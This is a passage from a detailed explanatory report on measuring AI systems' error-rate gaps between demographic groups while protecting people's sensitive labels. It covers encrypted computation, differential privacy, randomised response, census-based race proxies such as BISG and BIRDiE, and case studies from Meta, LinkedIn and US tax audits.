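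The design protects respondents from Meta, but it does not let outsiders hold Meta to account. According to *Privacy-Preserving AI*, an undated page from Oasis Labs, which helped build the system, only the organisation that owns the models learns the measurements. A Meta committee also decides which analyses to allow. OpenMined's software, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), is designed to let outside researchers send questions to a model's owner. But the owner must approve each question before the researchers get an answer, and could refuse an awkward one.

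Meta does not appear to have published any results from the survey or said whether it is still running. *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress* (Austin, 2023) describes several fairness projects but does not mention the survey. Meta continued to measure how evenly it shows housing advertisements to different groups, as a legal settlement with the US government requires. The independent reviewer, Guidehouse, verified that Meta had met its targets from May to August 2024, but those figures were based on estimates of users' race.

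Neither Meta nor InfoJobs has publicly shown that its method can find a subgroup failure in a working AI system. LinkedIn has published measurements of two of its ranking systems, but the two parties in that work are both teams within LinkedIn.

### When the operator enters false outcomes

An operator might enter false outcomes to hide its errors. Running the model inside the encrypted calculation prevents this, but the operator could still submit a fairer model than the one it uses. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest that the regulator keep a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved model. Someone who is refused a mortgage, for example, could then ask the regulator to check whether the approved model would have made the same decision. This works only if enough people ask. If the operator's real model decided 1% of cases differently from the approved model, and 50 users chosen at random requested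 a check, the chance of catching the operator would be about 40%.

An operator can also extract people's group labels by entering false outcomes. Suppose the operator reports an error for only one person. If the audit finds one error in group B, that person belongs to group B. An operator could test many people at once by entering 1 for the first person, 2 for the second, then 4, 8 and so on. A total of 37 for group B could only come from 1 + 4 + 32, so the first, third and sixth people are members.

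Meta's system includes what Oasis Labs calls zero-knowledge range proofs, which show that an encrypted number lies within a permitted range without revealing the number. Limiting each entry to 0 or 1 would stop the operator from testing many people in one request, but not from testing one person at a time. Adding noise would limit how much the operator learns from each request. In the running example, where about 4% of users belong to group B, noise at an epsilon of 1 means that a single request about one woman could raise the operator's estimate that she belongs to group B from 4% to at most 10%. The institutions adding the noise would also have to limit the number of requests. The InfoJobs protocol adds no noise and assumes that both sides follow the rules.

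### Results for a group of five

If an audit reports that the system made errors on all five members of a group, or on none, anyone who knows who is in the group learns what happened to each member. If it reports one error, the person affected knows that the system made no errors on the other four.

An error rate measured on only five people would not be very informative. With one error among the five, the simplest confidence interval that He and colleagues describe runs from −15% to 55%. With no errors, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the true error rate were certain to be zero. They recommend other formulas for small samples, and one of these, the Wilson interval, runs from 0% to 43% when there are no errors.

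The two sides can check under encryption whether a group meets a minimum size and withhold the result if the group is too small. LinkedIn sets minimum sizes and prohibits certain measurements, partly to prevent differencing attacks. He et al. also want minimum sizes, mainly to keep the metrics reliable, but leave the number to be decided for each use.

Frequent updates allow differencing attacks even in larger groups. If 13 of 33 applicants are women, the reported share is 39.39%. If one more person applies and the share rises to 41.18%, the new applicant is a woman, and if it falls to 38.24%, a man. With real ethnicity labels, the platform could infer the latest applicant's ethnicity from a dashboard that updated daily, even though it had never seen the label. If the figure covered only people who had answered and it did not change, the platform would know that the applicant had declined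 to answer, which the dummy values are meant to hide.

Combining job advertisements solves part of the problem. If five members of a group apply to each of 100 jobs, the platform can publish one result for 500 applications. But the average could hide that some employers treat the group much worse than others do.

### Chatbot replies and other outcomes without a right answer

The protocols require a number for each person, such as a 1 for a correct prediction. Face searches and diagnoses can be scored this way, at least in principle. A chatbot's advice about a difficult landlord is harder to score, because there may be many good replies and people may disagree about which ones are good.

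A person or another AI system therefore has to grade the replies before the encrypted calculation begins, and the grading may be biased. Suppose a chatbot gives bad replies to 5% of users in each group. The grader judges group A's replies correctly but marks 3% of the good replies to group B as bad, perhaps because it misunderstands dialect in the questions. The audit will report an error rate of 5% for group A and 7.9% for group B. This is almost the same gap as in the running example, but the chatbot has treated both groups equally well. A grader that is too lenient with replies to group B could also hide a real gap.

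Counting something more definite, such as how often the chatbot refuses to answer, requires no grader. But the groups may ask about different things, so a difference in refusal rates does not necessarily mean the chatbot serves one group worse.

Encryption makes a biased grader harder to detect. With readable records, an evaluator could reread the replies to group B that the grader marked as bad and check whether the grader was right, but in an encrypted audit nobody knows which replies those are. An evaluator could test the grader beforehand on conversations with volunteers who agree to share their group labels openly, although this still requires collecting some demographic data.

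## How small a gap a private audit can detect

Even with the right labels and correctly graded outcomes, an audit can report a gap that arose by chance or miss a real one. The system made 32 errors among group B's 400 members, but with a slightly different set of users it could easily have made 27 or 37. Privacy noise adds to this uncertainty. How much the noise matters depends on how uncertain the result already was and on whether the noise goes into the totals or into each person's label.

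### The uncertainty before any noise

Record each outcome as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If the system's long-run error rate for a group is r, a single outcome has a variance of r(1 − r), and the average of n independent outcomes has a variance of r(1 − r)/n. When an evaluator subtracts one group's rate from another's, the two variances add up. The standard error of the gap is therefore

SE = √[r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂].

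For groups A and B this gives

√(0.05 × 0.95/10,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/400) = √(0.00000475 + 0.000184) = 0.0137,

or 1.37 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 3-point gap, from 0.3 to 5.7 points, so the evaluator can only just rule out chance.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from group B. Even with an unlimited number of people in group A, the standard error would fall only to 1.36 points. If the true gap is 3 points, about 59% of audits this size would find a statistically significant difference. To raise that to 80%, a common target, an evaluator would need about 670 members of group B. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) was written because auditors had little guidance on such calculations, particularly when groups differ in size.

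The gap in true positive rates is easier to detect, even though only 80 members of group B were qualified. The gap is 15 points, about three times its standard error of 4.9 points.

### Noise added to the totals

If group B's size is public, the Laplace noise in its error rate has a standard deviation of 0.35 points (1.41/400) at an epsilon of 1 and 3.5 points at 0.1, as in the earlier table. The noise is independent of the sampling error, so the variances add up again. The total standard deviation is √(1.37² + 0.35²) = 1.42 points at an epsilon of 1 and about 3.8 points at 0.1.

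| Comparison with group A | Gap | Standard error without noise | With noise at ε = 1 | With noise at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Error rate, group B (400 people) | 3 points | 1.37 | 1.42 | 3.8 |
| True positive rate, group B (80 qualified) | 15 points | 4.9 | 5.2 | 18 |
| Error rate, a group of 40 with 4 errors | 5 points | 4.7 | 5.9 | 36 |

The loss of accuracy can also be expressed as the number of people an audit without noise would need to be equally accurate. At an epsilon of 1, the noisy error rate for group B is as accurate as an exact rate based on 375 people, so adding the noise has the same effect on accuracy as removing 25 people from the sample. At an epsilon of 0.1, the noisy rate is as accurate as an exact rate based on 51 people.

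The noise added to a rate for privacy shrinks in proportion to group size, while sampling error shrinks only with the square root of group size. Sampling error is therefore the larger of the two in a large enough group. With an error rate of 8%, the two are equal at 27 people when epsilon is 1 and at about 2,700 people when epsilon is 0.1.

For the group of 40, the result is inconclusive even without noise. A system with a true error rate of 5% will make at least 4 errors among 40 people about 14% of the time. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a Bayesian method for small groups, where the usual formulas are unreliable. The simplest version assumes that every error rate is equally likely before seeing the data, and gives a range of 4% to 23% for this group's rate. That range still includes group A's 5%.

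### Noise added to each person's label

These figures assume that someone holds the true labels. When people instead randomise their own labels (local differential privacy), the standard method is randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive survey questions. With two groups, each person's device reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the other label the rest of the time. At an epsilon of 1, it reports the true label 73.1% of the time. A report of "group B" is e times as likely from a member of group B as from a member of group A, which is the largest ratio this epsilon allows.

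Suppose the operator knows which 532 people its system got wrong, and receives a randomised label for each of them. On average, 23.4 of group B's 32 errors keep the right label, but 134.5 of group A's 500 errors arrive labelled "B". The operator sees about 157.9 errors for group B, most of which belong to group A. It can correct for this because it knows how often devices change the label:

(157.9 − 0.269 × 532)/(0.731 − 0.269) = 32.

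The correction is right on average, but any single result may be far off. Each of the 532 labels has a variance of 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197, so the number labelled "B" has a standard deviation of √(532 × 0.197) = 10.2. The correction divides by 0.462, which raises this to 22.1 errors, or 5.5 percentage points of group B's error rate. If the operator must also estimate the group's size from the randomised labels, the figure is about 5.4 points, because the noise in the two estimates partly cancels out. The estimated error rate could easily be anywhere from −3% to 19%, so the audit cannot reliably detect a 3-point gap.

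A different way of randomising the label would not help the audit detect a smaller gap. At a given local epsilon, randomised response has the lowest variance of any method that reports one of two values, according to *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026).

An evaluator who forgot to correct for the randomised labels would measure an error rate of 5.3% for group B and 5.0% for group A, so a 3-point gap would look like a quarter of a point. In *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020) prove that if a system ignores the randomised label when it makes decisions, and the evaluator has unlimited data, there is no gap between the randomised groups exactly when there is none between the true groups. Any gap that does exist looks smaller than it is, and they show how to correct the measured gap for any number of groups.

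They also prove a limit on the error that remains after the correction. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of people, but grows rapidly as epsilon or the smallest group's share of the data falls. For the qualified members of group B, who are 80 of the 10,400 users, it is far above 100 percentage points even at an epsilon of 1. The limit therefore guarantees nothing about an audit of this size, although it does show what makes an audit harder.

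Mozannar and colleagues mainly wanted to train fairer systems with such labels. Their method trains a model on half of the data and uses the other half to correct its decisions. On the Adult dataset, a standard collection of 48,842 US census records used to predict income, the corrected model treated men and women more equally at every level of privacy they tried, but it was less accurate.

### How many people the local method needs

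With central noise, the agency adds one random number to the count, whereas with randomised response, every error in the larger group adds some noise to the smaller group's result. The next table shows the noise in the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, for assumed error rates of 5% and 8%, except that the group of 40 has a rate of 10%.

| Group A | Group B | Sampling error | Central, ε = 1 | Central, ε = 0.1 | Local, ε = 1 |
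|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 40 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 35 | 54 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 4,000 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 0.14 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 5,200 | 5,200 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.96 |

The last row has the same total population as the second, but the local noise is only a sixth as large because the two groups are the same size. Local privacy is therefore much more practical for comparing men and women than for comparing a small ethnic minority with everyone else. If both groups grew in proportion, an evaluator would need about 320,000 users to detect the 3-point gap 80% of the time with local noise at an epsilon of 1, compared with about 17,000 with exact labels.

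A higher epsilon also makes smaller gaps detectable. LinkedIn uses a local epsilon of 4.5 for its members' survey answers, which changes 5.26% of labels across six ethnic categories. With two groups, the same epsilon would change 1.1% of labels, and the noise in group B's error rate would fall to 0.6 points. But at 4.5, a given label can be 90 times as likely to be reported for a member of one group as for a member of another. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this alone is weak protection and rely on encryption and deletion for most of the privacy.

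If the system runs on people's phones, the operator may also lack the outcomes. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, designed a method for this case. Each phone tests the model on its owner's data, then randomises both the group label and the performance score. If the label changes, the phone resets the score to zero before randomising it, so that the owner's score doesn't distort the other group's average.

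The paper's method needs ten million phones to measure a gap to within one percentage point with 99% probability at an epsilon of 1.86. With 100,000 phones, the same epsilon guarantees only that the result is within ten points. The paper describes these limits as overly conservative, and tests on a simulated system support this, but the error grows quickly for groups that make up less than 1% of users. The paper notes that Siri had half a billion active users in 2018, so the method could work for the largest consumer products. A hospital or a city government would rarely have enough people.

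### Testing many groups at once

An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which group a system fails. Suppose users fall into six ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands. There are 12 groups defined by one characteristic, 44 defined by two (such as older women) and 48 defined by all three, for a total of 104. If the system treated all of them equally and the evaluator accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm in each test, about five groups would still appear to have a significant gap.

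The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A gap must then be about 3.5 times its standard error to be significant, instead of 1.96 times. For a group the size of B, the smallest significant gap rises from 2.7 to 4.8 points, so the evaluator would dismiss the 3-point gap even without privacy noise. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because the groups overlap, but the evaluator still needs some correction.

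Privacy noise raises the threshold further. The 104 groups fill seven overlapping tables, one for each characteristic, one for each pair and one for all three. If an agency divides an epsilon of 1 equally among the tables, each count has noise with a standard deviation of 9.9 errors. For group B that is 2.5 points, and a gap would have to reach about 14 points to be detected. Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than normally distributed noise does, which matters when the threshold is so strict.

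The agency would do better to publish only the table that crosses all three characteristics and let the evaluator add up its cells. Each ethnic group then consists of eight cells, each with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the noise in their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41 × √8 = 4 errors. For group B, this is 1 percentage point, and the threshold is about 6 points. That is much lower than 14 points, but still too high to detect the gap in the example.

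Evaluators can also test fewer groups. For a system that ranks members, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared them with everyone else. The test uses pairs of people in neighbouring positions in a ranked list, and six separate groups would have produced 15 pairings of groups, many of them rare. LinkedIn found no significant evidence that the system ranked the combined group unfairly. However, if a system fails only Native American members, results for the much larger Black and Hispanic groups could easily hide the failure.

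For a second system, which recommends items to members, LinkedIn kept all six groups and again found no significant difference. It counts a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not all overlap. This rule is stricter than testing the gap directly, so it will miss some gaps that a direct test would find. In the running example, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 4.6% to 5.4% for group A and 5.3% to 10.7% for group B. These overlap slightly, although the gap itself is significant. LinkedIn calculates its intervals by resampling, so in a case this close they might or might not overlap.

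### What simulated audits found

Zaccour and colleagues tested how much an auditor's conclusions depend on the form of the data. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and another to predict who had public health insurance among 221,702 people in New York State. They set aside 30% of each dataset for auditing and compared outcomes by race. They also created versions with a very large racial gap by moving 95% of people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group.

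They then gave a simulated auditor less data, noisier data or artificial data, and checked how often its estimates fell within the 95% range from the full audit. The table shows the results for the versions with a large gap.

| What the auditor received | Health insurance | Parole |
|---|---:|---:|
| Noisy tables, full audit sample, ε = 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy tables, full audit sample, ε = 0.05 | 73% | 63% |
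| Noisy tables, 5,000 people, ε = 1 | 46% | 99% |
| Noisy tables, 1,000 people, ε = 1 | 20% | 52% |
| Real records, 30% of the audit sample | 64% | 65% |
| Real records, 3% of the audit sample | 20% | 18% |
| Synthetic records | under 1% | under 1% |

Most of the loss in the smaller noisy tables probably comes from the sample size. For health insurance, 3% of the audit sample is about 2,000 people, and their real records did no better than a noisy table for 1,000 people. An estimate outside the range also doesn't necessarily mislead anyone if the gap is large. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that an epsilon of 0.5 is enough for reliable conclusions with 1,000 people, and 0.05 with more than 5,000.

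This is encouraging for agencies that want to publish noisy tables, but the groups compared in both original datasets are large. The smaller racial group makes up 43% of the parole data and 21% of the health data. Group B makes up less than 4% of its population, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 38 of its members.

Smaller gaps were harder to measure. When the true gap in the parole model's selection rates was 7 percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. For samples of 500, the share was 25%. Sampling error alone should cause this mistake less often, so some of the variation probably comes from how the experiment resampled the data and retrained the model.

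Auditors with individual records could also underestimate a large gap, or miss it, if they had to run the model themselves and the records lacked one important variable. Removing 1% of the disadvantaged group's values for the five most important variables left, on average, 72% of estimates within the range.

Synthetic records did worst. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators, which learn patterns from real data and then produce records of fictional people that fit those patterns. All four understated the gaps. Data from PrivBayes, the one designed for differential privacy, made the groups look equally treated whatever the true gap was. An operator who released such data in good faith could appear to have a fair system even if the system was unfair.

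*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In its scheme, an operator runs its model on its own records and releases a private version of the results, so an auditor doesn't have to invent test cases. The paper uses a model that predicts income in California to show why invented cases are a problem. The gap between men's and women's selection rates was 1 point, and auditors who used people from another state would have misjudged this gap by 13 points on average.

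The tests of the scheme used 32,561 records from the Adult dataset and 378,816 from a newer census-based collection, Folktables. One version of the scheme randomises every column of each record, and the other two produce synthetic records using generators called MST and AIM. At an epsilon of 10, the synthetic records gave much more accurate results than test cases drawn at random, while the randomised records did about as well as those test cases or better. At smaller epsilons, accuracy fell, and the synthetic results on Folktables became unstable.

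The two studies' findings on synthetic data probably differ because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues specified which relationships their generators should preserve, including the table that crosses group, true outcome and prediction. An agency could publish that table with added noise, as in the interview example, without generating synthetic records. Synthetic records would be more useful for unplanned questions, but the relationships those questions depend on are the ones a generator is most likely to lose.

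The high epsilon also makes the results for randomised records less impressive, because at an epsilon of 10, randomised response changes a two-valued label only about once in 22,000 records. An audit of 5,000 people would most likely contain no changed gender labels.

### Exact results from secure computation

Secure multiparty computation seems better suited to small groups, where noise does the most damage, because its results are exact. For the group of 40, the standard error would be 4.7 points, compared with 5.9 under central noise at an epsilon of 1. The improvement over local noise would be much larger, since local noise adds 54 points, enough to make any result meaningless.

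Secure computation does not stop the results from exposing individuals. Mozannar and colleagues credit this objection to *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018), which instead develops methods for training fair models with differential privacy. An auditor might notice an operator that enters an error for only one person, because the request would look strange.

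*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) shows that such requests can also look normal. In its hypothetical company, a compliance team holds the labels and tells the developers how large the gap is for each model they submit. If two models differ in their decision about only one person, they are about equally accurate, but the change in the gap reveals that person's group.

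The developers can also uncover everyone's label with fewer requests than there are people. Hamman and colleagues took 100 people from the Adult dataset, about 10% of them Black and the rest white, and made 40 versions of an income model by slightly changing its scores at random. The models had an average accuracy of 86%. They then looked for the smallest set of people who could explain the 40 exact gaps, and recovered the race of all 100. With 25 models they got 63% right, averaged across the two groups, compared with 50% for guessing. For 1,000 people they needed 400 models.

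The number of models needed grows roughly with the size of the smaller group, so a small minority is easiest to expose. Reporting only the size of the gap, and not which group does worse, doesn't prevent the attack. The developers can still sort people into two groups, and the smaller one is usually easy to identify. A company that audits every new version of its model could collect enough answers without intending to.

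Hamman and colleagues propose adding noise suited to the particular dataset. Ordinary Laplace noise on the gap must be large enough to protect a group of only two people, where changing one label could move the gap by 50 percentage points. Their method adds less noise when the smaller group has more members, and in their tests it was more accurate than ordinary Laplace noise at the same epsilon. But at an epsilon of 100, the developers could still recover 67% of the labels from 40 models. Splitting a total epsilon of 10 evenly across 40 answers would leave 0.25 for each. At that level, adding Laplace noise to the error count for a group of ten would produce noise in its error rate with a standard deviation of 57 percentage points.

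A single audit can combine the two protections with a modest loss of precision. If two servers each add noise at an epsilon of 1 inside the encrypted calculation, the standard error of the gap for group B rises from 1.37 to 1.46 points. For the group of 40, it rises from 4.7 to 6.9 points, but that result was already inconclusive without the noise.

A larger sample would do the most to improve the estimate for that group. If 40 new members used the system every month, an evaluator could wait a year and publish one result for 480 people. With the same noise and the same error rates, the 5-point gap would be more than three times its standard error of about 1.4 points. But the system could go on failing the group for a year before anyone had good evidence of it.

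## Inferring group membership from published census tables

Secure computation and added noise help only if somebody has the group labels. Evaluators who have no labels and do not want to ask for them can use BISG, the proxy method based on surnames, addresses and census tables. The RAND Corporation developed it for health research. As *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) notes, researchers have since applied it to policing, lending and evictions.

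### How BISG combines a surname with an address

For a person with surname s who lives in neighbourhood g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)],

where the sum covers every group r′. One census table gives the racial make-up of each common surname, and another gives the share of each group that lives in each neighbourhood.

Suppose 60% of the people with a particular woman's surname belong to group X and 40% to group Y. Her neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of all members of X in the country and 0.4% of all members of Y. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for X and 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for Y. The probability that she belongs to X is therefore 0.0006/0.0022, or about 27%, down from 60% on her surname alone.

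Most of her neighbours may still belong to X. If X has 10 million members nationally and Y has 1 million, the neighbourhood contains 10,000 members of X and 4,000 of Y. But her address is evidence for Y, because a member of Y is four times as likely to live there as a member of X. The surname figures already account for X being the larger group.

The formula assumes that surname and location are independent within each group. This is not quite true, partly because the census categories are broad. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Asian Americans named Kim, who are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in Los Angeles's Koreatown.

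BISG still works fairly well for many people. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) tested it on a million voters in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. With block-level census figures, the group BISG rated most likely was correct for 79.6% of them. However, guessing "white" every time would have been correct for about 71%. The probabilities are more useful than these guesses, provided that they match actual frequencies, so that, for example, about 27% of the people given a 27% probability of belonging to a group do belong to it.

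### Two ways to turn probabilities into a gap

An evaluator can assign each person to the likeliest group, or to a group whose probability exceeds some threshold, and then compare error rates as usual. The alternative is to count each person partly in every group. If pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to group B, and yᵢ is 1 if the system made an error about them, the weighted error rate for group B is

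Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

Both methods can be wrong even when every probability is correct. Suppose all 10,400 users in the running example live in the same area, so that only their surnames distinguish them. Of the 500 users with certain surnames, 300 (60%) belong to group B. Of the other 9,900 users, 100 (about 1%) belong to group B. The system makes errors on 8% of group B and 5% of group A, whatever their surnames, so it makes 34 errors among the 500 and 498 among the rest.

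Assigning people to their most likely group puts all 500 in group B, with an error rate of 6.8%, and everyone else in group A, with a rate of 5.0%. The gap appears to be 1.8 percentage points instead of 3. Weighting gives error rates of 6.4% for group B and 5.1% for group A, a gap of 1.3 points. It attributes 60% of the 34 errors among the 500 to group B, although group B's members account for 24 of them, or 71%.

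Suppose instead that the system fails 10% of the 500 users with these surnames and 5% of everyone else, regardless of group. Weighting then gives the exact gap between the groups, while assignment exaggerates it.

| Cause of the extra errors | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belonging to group B | 3.0 points | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Having one of the surnames | 3.7 points | 5.0 | 3.7 |

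Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out when each method goes wrong. Weighting misestimates the gap only if group membership is still related to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. If the disadvantaged group does worse than others among these people, weighting understates the gap, and if it does better, weighting overstates the gap. Assignment has several sources of error, which can add up or cancel out.

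In one of their examples, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and rejects everyone in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points, but an evaluator who assumed that everyone belonged to their neighbourhood's majority group would report a gap of 100 points.

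Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which lenders had recorded applicants' race. They estimated race from addresses alone, because the public data contain no names. Assignment exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. A stricter threshold made assignment worse. Raising it from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants assigned to no group from 6.5% to 63%, and those still assigned were less typical of their groups.

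The US consumer finance regulator relied on BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a car lender, and critics said the method overstated disparities. Chen and colleagues' results give that criticism some support, but in the North Carolina test, assignment badly understated a gap.

Weighting could work well if an AI system's decisions depend only on known inputs and the evaluator uses all of those inputs to estimate group membership. But census tables do not show how race relates to most of the information an AI system uses, such as browsing history. Error rates are even harder to estimate by group, because whether a decision is an error also depends on the right answer, which the inputs don't fully determine.

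### Using surnames to correct the estimate

Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), a method by McCartan and colleagues, allows race to affect the outcome directly. It assumes instead that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics.

The first case in the table meets this requirement. If b and a are the unknown error rates for groups B and A, the two sets of surnames give two equations:

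0.60b + 0.40a = 6.8%
0.01b + 0.99a = 5.0%.

Before rounding, the only solution is b = 8% and a = 5%, so the method recovers the 3-point gap. Real data have thousands of surnames and only a few groups, and BIRDiE finds the rates that fit best. The correction also makes the estimate less precise. In this example the standard error of the gap is about 1.9 points, compared with 1.37 when the evaluator knows everyone's group, so the 3-point gap is no longer statistically significant.

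In North Carolina, the share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. Weighting put this gap at 24.1 points and assignment at 32.5, while BIRDiE's best version came much closer, at 48.5. The software took less than half a minute on a laptop. But party registration is probably a favourable test for BIRDiE, because two white voters in the same area are unlikely to differ in politics just because they have different surnames.

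The method fails when a system's output depends on names. In the second case in the table, the same equations would give a gap of 8.5 points when the true gap is 3.7. Software that screens CVs or checks identities could easily have this problem. Surnames can also indicate national origin, which may affect outcomes within a broad category such as "Asian". McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and checking whether the estimate changes.

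*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) shows that simpler regressions give similar results to BIRDiE in large samples. It also tries leaving out the address when estimating race, because where someone lives may affect a credit decision in ways that have nothing to do with race. Leaving out the address makes the estimate of each person's group less accurate.

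### What separate datasets can establish without these assumptions

An evaluator who trusts neither assumption can still work out the range of possible gaps. The operator's data show errors by surname, and the census shows race by surname, but no dataset shows errors by race. Among the 500 users in the example, group B could account for anywhere from none to all of the 34 errors. Only 100 of the other 9,900 users belong to group B, so it could account for between 0 and 100 of their errors. Group B's error rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 33.5%.

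This range is narrower than the 0% to 100% range without surnames, but it doesn't show which group the system serves worse. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2022) shows how to calculate the narrowest range that the two datasets allow for several measures of disparity. More data of the same kind would not shrink that range, because neither dataset records race and outcome together.

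Better predictors of race would narrow the range of possible gaps. Suppose the evaluator used surnames to identify 400 users, 390 of them in group B, and the system made 32 errors among these users and 500 among the rest. At most 10 of the 32 errors could belong to group A, and at most 10 of the other 500 could belong to group B. Group B's error rate would then lie between 5.5% and 10.5%, and the gap between 0.4 and 5.6 points. The evaluator could be sure that the system had a higher error rate on group B, at least among the users evaluated. But few American surnames come close to predicting so accurately whether someone is Black or white.

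### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Researchers have nevertheless used proxies to uncover a large racial disparity in US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service does not ask taxpayers their race or use race to select returns for audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) used first name, surname and address to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. It found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

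The lower end of the range comes from weighting, and the upper end comes from a regression similar to the pair of equations above. The true value lies between these estimates if two conditions hold. Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black must be audited more often. Among taxpayers of the same race, those whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black must also be audited more often. The researchers checked these conditions on taxpayers they could match to North Carolina's voter records.

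Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. When the researchers simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit, selecting the claimants who had underreported the most tax did not lead to higher audit rates for Black claimants. In May 2023 the head of the tax agency told the Senate that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face more audits than their share of the population would suggest.

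The study had advantages that an outside evaluator of an AI system would usually lack. It used the agency's own records, which covered a very large number of taxpayers, and the gap was so wide that even the lower estimate was substantial. If the agency had audited Black taxpayers only 10% more often, weighting might have shown almost no gap.

### LinkedIn's system

Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe the original version of LinkedIn's system, Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation, which adds survey answers, encryption and noise to BISG. The responsible AI team, which holds the information on race, and a product team carry out each measurement in five steps.

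1. The responsible AI team randomises the answers of the few members who have stated their race in the company's survey, using an epsilon of 4.5.
2. For everyone else, the team calculates six BISG probabilities from surname and postcode. It then lowers any probability above 82.5%, in the survey answers as well as the estimates, and spreads the difference over the other categories. This makes it hard to tell who answered the survey.
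3. The teams match their records using the double encryption described earlier. The responsible AI team deletes its readable table, and the product team shuffles the encrypted rows before returning them.
4. The product team encrypts the outcomes in a form that allows addition. The responsible AI team multiplies each encrypted outcome by the probabilities for that row and adds up the results for each group.
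5. The product team decrypts the totals.

Weighting suits this arrangement because it only requires multiplying outcomes by numbers that one side can read, then adding the results. With the settings in the paper, the system matched two tables of a million rows in about 8 minutes, and two tables of 20 million rows in less than an hour.

Neither team sees a member's identity, race probabilities and outcomes together. LinkedIn does not store estimates of individual members' race, requires approval for each new measurement and lets members opt out. It rejected an earlier design that would have kept randomised survey answers in an encrypted table, partly because the table would have permanently attached false labels to some members.

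The privacy protection has gaps. Differential privacy covers only the survey answers. LinkedIn adds no separate noise to the totals, so it relies on minimum sizes and internal rules to prevent differencing attacks. The responsible AI team can also read the race probabilities during the fourth step and might recognise a rare combination of surname and postcode from its six probabilities, although the corresponding outcomes stay encrypted. Both teams work for the same company, which could in principle order them to combine their data.

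The measurements are a greater weakness. This version used weighting, which tends to understate gaps, and did not correct for the randomised answers. Lowering the highest probabilities mixes the groups further. Even a member who has stated her race counts at most 82.5% towards her own group. A finding of no difference from such a system is therefore weak evidence that the groups are treated equally.

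In a demonstration without the encrypted calculation, LinkedIn estimated that 23.3% of white members and 21.9% of Black members held senior jobs. An earlier analysis that used only survey answers found 34.6% and 33.4%. The gap between the groups is similar in both, but the much higher percentages in the survey analysis suggest that people who answer the survey differ considerably from other members, which is a good reason not to rely on the survey alone. A second demonstration compared false positive rates for a hypothetical model and found 0.121% for white members and 0.126% for Black members.

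### Disability and first names

BISG is much less useful for groups that do not differ in surname or address. Disability is an extreme case because surnames are almost no help in predicting it, so the evaluator has to rely on differences between neighbourhoods.

Suppose half of 10,400 users live in areas where 10% of people are disabled and half in areas where 20% are, and the system makes errors on 8% of disabled users and 5% of others. The areas would then have error rates of 5.3% and 5.6%. If the evaluator weighted users by the share of disabled people in their area, the estimated gap between disabled and other users would be 0.06 percentage points instead of 3. A regression of errors on that share would be right on average, but with a standard error of about 4.5 points, compared with 0.7 if the evaluator knew who was disabled. To match that precision, the evaluator would need nearly 40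 times as many users. Even then, the result would be wrong if the areas differed in anything else that affects errors, such as age or income, so in practice someone has to ask users whether they are disabled.

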